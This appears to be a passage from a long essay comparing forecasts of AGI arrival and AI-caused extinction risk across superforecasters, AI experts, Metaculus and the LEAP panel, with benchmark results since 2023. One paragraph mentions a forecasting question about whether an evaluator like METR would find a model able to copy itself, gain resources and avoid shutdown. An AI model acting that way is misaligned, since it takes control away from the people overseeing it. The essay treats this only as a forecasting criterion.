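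Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. The later survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters said 1% and AI experts said 6%. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' answer was more than four times their earlier figure for extinction caused by AI. But the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify AI as the cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so the apparent increase may come from the wording.

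The superforecasters mainly doubted that anything could kill enough people to cause extinction, which the question defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Participants who were more worried replied that an advanced AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or change the environment for its own purposes regardless of who survived. Knowing when AGI will arrive does little to settle these arguments, because they are about what a much more intelligent system could do.

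Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this. That is plausible, especially for superforecasters, but the institute had not tested it. Participants could also consider a risk unlikely and still give it priority. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

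### The arguments over timing

One team attributed its disagreement to the periods of history its members considered. Those who forecast early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others considered about 75 years of AI, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Both groups could cite base rates, because forecasts of AGI had tended to be too early and recent forecasts of specific abilities had often been too late. The failed AGI forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of an early date, but they are not evidence for 2060 over 2040.

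The teams also disagreed about scaling. Some members thought that developers could reach AGI by training bigger versions of existing systems, while others expected to need at least one theoretical breakthrough, and nobody knows how to predict when that would come. One team warned that growth which will eventually level off looks exponential in its early phase, so the trend cannot be used to predict when it will end. One team cited a note from AI Impacts, according to which the recent growth in spending on computing could last only a few more years, because spending would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budgets of even the largest companies.

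A model built by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gives a rough measure of this part of the disagreement. It estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. With Cotra's 2020 inputs, the model gave a 46% chance that they could afford it by 2050. With the superforecasters' forecasts for some of those inputs, it gave about 20%. Most of the difference came from how fast they expected computing to get cheaper and spending on the most expensive training runs to grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a similar model by the research group Epoch, which extrapolates past trends and gives a median of 2036. The superforecasters did not endorse either model, and when asked directly about transformative AI, they gave much lower probabilities than Cotra's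 model did even with their inputs.

Some of the delay in the forecasts came more from the question's requirements than from expectations about AI. One team doubted that anyone would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities. It thought they might first appear together in a much stronger system, whose developers might not test it on Montezuma's Revenge. Johnston had the same worry about the weak AGI question until Gato came out, and the team's summary cites Gato as the counterargument. A date of 2060 therefore includes some probability that capable systems exist earlier but nobody has tested them on all four tasks.

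### Which group deserves more weight

The experts were volunteers, not a random sample of their professions. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked volunteers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Commenters under the institute's announcement cited figures showing that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the most serious dangers to humanity. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate than the superforecasters (51% compared with 19%). One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more willing to accept arguments that humanity could go extinct this century.

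This weakens any claim that the tournament measured what AI experts in general believe. It is only weak evidence that the experts were wrong, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it. Their date was also not extreme for the field. In the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022, researchers gave 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, a much harder test than the tournament's.

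The case for trusting the superforecasters rests on their track record, which they earned mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Hadshar says there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or to distant and unprecedented events. The experts have no established record on long-range forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

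Some forecasters with strong records expect AGI sooner. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Alexander has singled out for its strong results, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It used a demanding Turing test, in which the AI competes with a person from the top 5% who can consult experts. Its 31% is far above the 1% chance that superforecasters gave to Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists. Samotsvety made its forecast in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so newer information may explain some of the difference.

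Reciprocal scores seem to support the sceptics. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts (five people) put it at 0.24%. Both figures are below the superforecasters' overall median. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts together. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, that could also explain the pattern, because anyone close to the majority view would score well whether or not the majority is right.

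### Why four months of argument changed so few minds

The institute offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. The spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. There were nine AI experts, so one or two of them could have caused that increase.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. They think participants more likely looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would come soon enough to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried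 others were. The first finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after several decades would make the same forecasts.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One said that a single initial forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details. He never felt any connection with his team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another could not remember changing his mind in a written comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A third thought strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

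In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up study that gave participants a better chance to argue. They were 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two groups largely understood each other's arguments but had barely converged. Poor communication is therefore unlikely to explain the larger tournament's result, though it may have contributed.

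The study also took place after GPT-4's release, but it did not repeat the tournament, since the institute chose the study's participants because they disagreed. In July 2023, Hadshar wrote that the tournament's participants were no longer updating their forecasts, so there is no forecast from after GPT-4 to compare with their 2060 date.

The researchers had hoped to find near-term events that would bring the two groups together. They asked participants how their forecasts would change if certain things happened by 2030. Even the best of these questions could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate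 from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. By the averaging rule behind Yudkowsky's complaint, their estimate without such a finding should be

$$\frac{0.1\% - 0.01 \times 1\%}{0.99} \approx 0.09\%.$$

So the sceptics would take the finding seriously, but they expected to reach 2030 without it and with almost the same opinion as before.

Karger thinks the disagreement comes from longer-range expectations and from general views about how fragile the world is. The tournament partly supports this, because participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and pandemics. The two groups in the follow-up study agreed on more than their risk estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics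 gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of an outcome such as extinction, or the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. Karger adds that the two groups may have pictured quite different systems when they agreed on the date of powerful AI.

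## What has happened since 2023, and which forecasts it favours

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI later reached. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests dozens of subjects and is also used in Metaculus's strong AGI question, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

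| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each result between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. Multiplying those ratios favours the experts by about 65 to one, but this assumes the four results were independent. All four probably happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so the real figure is much lower. On the Olympiad, the experts were about as sceptical as Christiano, who had said 8% in his bet with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's 16% was closer than either group's figure.

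Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Climate technology partly explains why the experts had no overall lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only in AI. Perhaps specialists are generally optimistic about their own technology, and those in AI happened to be right.

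Individual participants also did worse than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Medians of many forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. The rules' success therefore only modestly supports the participants who had extrapolated AI trends over decades.

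These results matter more for the dispute over dates than for the one over extinction. The tournament's definition of advanced AI included a test across many fields, and superforecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on such tests. That counts against their date of 2060, and somewhat against the experts' 2046, because the experts had also considered all four results unlikely. But a high score on MMLU is weak evidence about whether an AI could or would kill everyone. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-range risk. That accuracy score mixes AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, so it could hide a link between accuracy on AI in particular and views on risk.

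In another contest, between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of progress on MATH and other benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. They continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The stated confidence of the Metaculus crowd and of Steinhardt himself best matched what happened. This is some reason to take the crowd's earlier AGI dates seriously, though predicting a benchmark score over the next year or two is much easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

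The next batch of tournament questions, including the one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, comes due in 2030.

### Metaculus since spring 2023

After falling steeply in 2022 and early 2023, Metaculus's strong AGI median moved in both directions. It was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, but by the end of October 2025 it had risen to June 2033, about where it had been in March 2023. At some point between mid-May and late October 2026 it was 8 November 2030, and in December 2026 it was 15 April 2030.

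The ranges in brackets run from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance.

| When | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| Probably late March or April 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | – |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
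| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | – |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The strong median is now only about a year and a half earlier than the one The Decoder reported in spring 2023, and about three years earlier than Leong's rounded figure for 24 March 2023. Anyone who compared only the 2023 and current figures might conclude that forecasters had learned little in between.

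But a median should move later if time passes and nothing else changes. In February 2025, the community gave strong AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. Suppose a forecaster with the same view learned nothing up to December 2026 except that it had not arrived. About 26% of her original probability would have gone, leaving 74%. Half of that is 37%, so her new median would be the date by which her old forecast had reached

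$$26\% + 37\% = 63\%.$$

Judging by the old quartiles, that date is around 2033 or 2034. The median in December 2026 was still April 2030, so something else brought the date forward by three or four years. The cause may have been news about AI or a change in who was forecasting, since the number of forecasters had grown from 1,499 to about 1,900. By the same arithmetic, the passage of time accounts for perhaps half of the rise during 2025.

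Metaculus's forecasts have also become more consistent with each other. In March 2023, King noticed that the strong median was too late to fit the community's forecast for superintelligence. In mid-2026, the community expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI, while the weak and strong medians were 38 months apart. The strong date still looks too late, but by less than a year instead of more than four. This is only a rough check, because adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total.

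### Why the weak question is still open

The weak median kept moving later. In March 2023 it was a little over two years away, and in December 2024 Metaculus showed a date exactly two years ahead. The medians Metaculus showed in July and August 2025 were both less than two years away, and by the end of October the median was almost two years away again. Only the 2026 reading is clearly closer, at somewhere between 10 and 16 months away.

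The median of January 2026 that The Decoder reported has passed, and Metaculus still listed the question as open months later. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a median of January 2026 leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later. Someone who was certain in 2023 that no system would qualify by January 2026 would have given this outcome a probability of 100%, so it favours their forecast over the community's by two to one.

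Repeatedly forecasting a wait of about two years looks worse, but it is not absurd either. If the chance of success is the same every year, a median wait of two years corresponds to a 29% chance per year. The probability of waiting $t$ years without success is then

$$2^{-t/2}.$$

Over the little more than three years from March 2023 to mid-2026, the chance comes to roughly one in three. Forecasters who were right about the yearly chance could easily have been that unlucky.

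There is also some doubt about how much of the delay reflects AI's abilities. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Mollick returned to the subject in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert.

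The tally counts passes by three different models, but the question requires one system to pass every test. That is probably a minor obstacle, since later language models can generally do what earlier ones could. The Turing test is more doubtful, because fooling people in casual conversation would not satisfy Metaculus's adversarial version.

Montezuma's Revenge is also awkward because the player has to complete long sequences of moves before scoring any points, so a program learning by trial and error gets very little feedback. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was still open in November 2025 with a median of 29 April 2026. It allows less than 30 minutes of learning, while the weak question allows the equivalent of almost 100 hours, so an AI could fail the shorter test and still pass the longer one.

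Developers may have little reason to try, as Johnston and one of the tournament's teams had suspected. A company gains little by training a leading model on an Atari game from 1984. If the game is the only test left, the forecasters may have been wrong partly about what companies would choose to do.

### What experts and superforecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results, including a forecast date for AGI under a demanding definition.

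To count, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It may cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

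Experts' answers therefore imply that AGI is as likely as not by about 2057, rather than by 2050. Given a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, a 50% overall chance corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast, because $0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625$. That is halfway between the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065. The result is approximate because it combines medians from different people's answers.

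Even so, superforecasters appear to have moved a long way since 2022. Back then, they gave 2060 as the date for passing four tests, a much easier standard than outperforming leading professionals across all non-physical work. In the survey that followed the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey's definition was stricter than LEAP's in one respect, because it covered all human labour, but the difference is still large. The superforecasters in LEAP now give a slightly earlier date than the experts, the reverse of the tournament result. The two projects used different samples, so some of the change may come from who took part.

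A comparison within LEAP avoids that problem. In summer 2025 and again in this round, the institute asked participants how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale for technologies, where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

LEAP's AGI date is also a forecast of what other panelists will say. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises an earlier LEAP question in which participants predicted how many panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030. Its main complaint is that even the slowest scenario was close to AGI. The AGI question has clearer criteria, but it still depends on a majority vote. If panelists are slow to agree that a system qualifies,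 the date could fall years after the technology arrives.

Forecasts of nearer events have mostly put them too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. He adds that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

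Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

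Todd's own forecasts were often too low as well. As a member of LEAP, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he forecast a rate between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. He also overlooked that on a hard benchmark, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

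Todd's comparison is informal, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports better results for a different group of forecasters. Their median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. So forecasters did not always underestimate progress, at least a year ahead. Most were also right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now, as Todd acknowledges. This matters for LEAP's AGI date because LEAP defines AGI in terms of doing people's jobs, and high benchmark scores have not yet led to that on a large scale.

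In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

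The group changed its forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and his co-authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their milestone covers only AI research, while LEAP's covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The gap between the two dates should depend on how quickly automated researchers could produce systems able to do all those other jobs. LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates six months before this update, so their answers do not reflect it.
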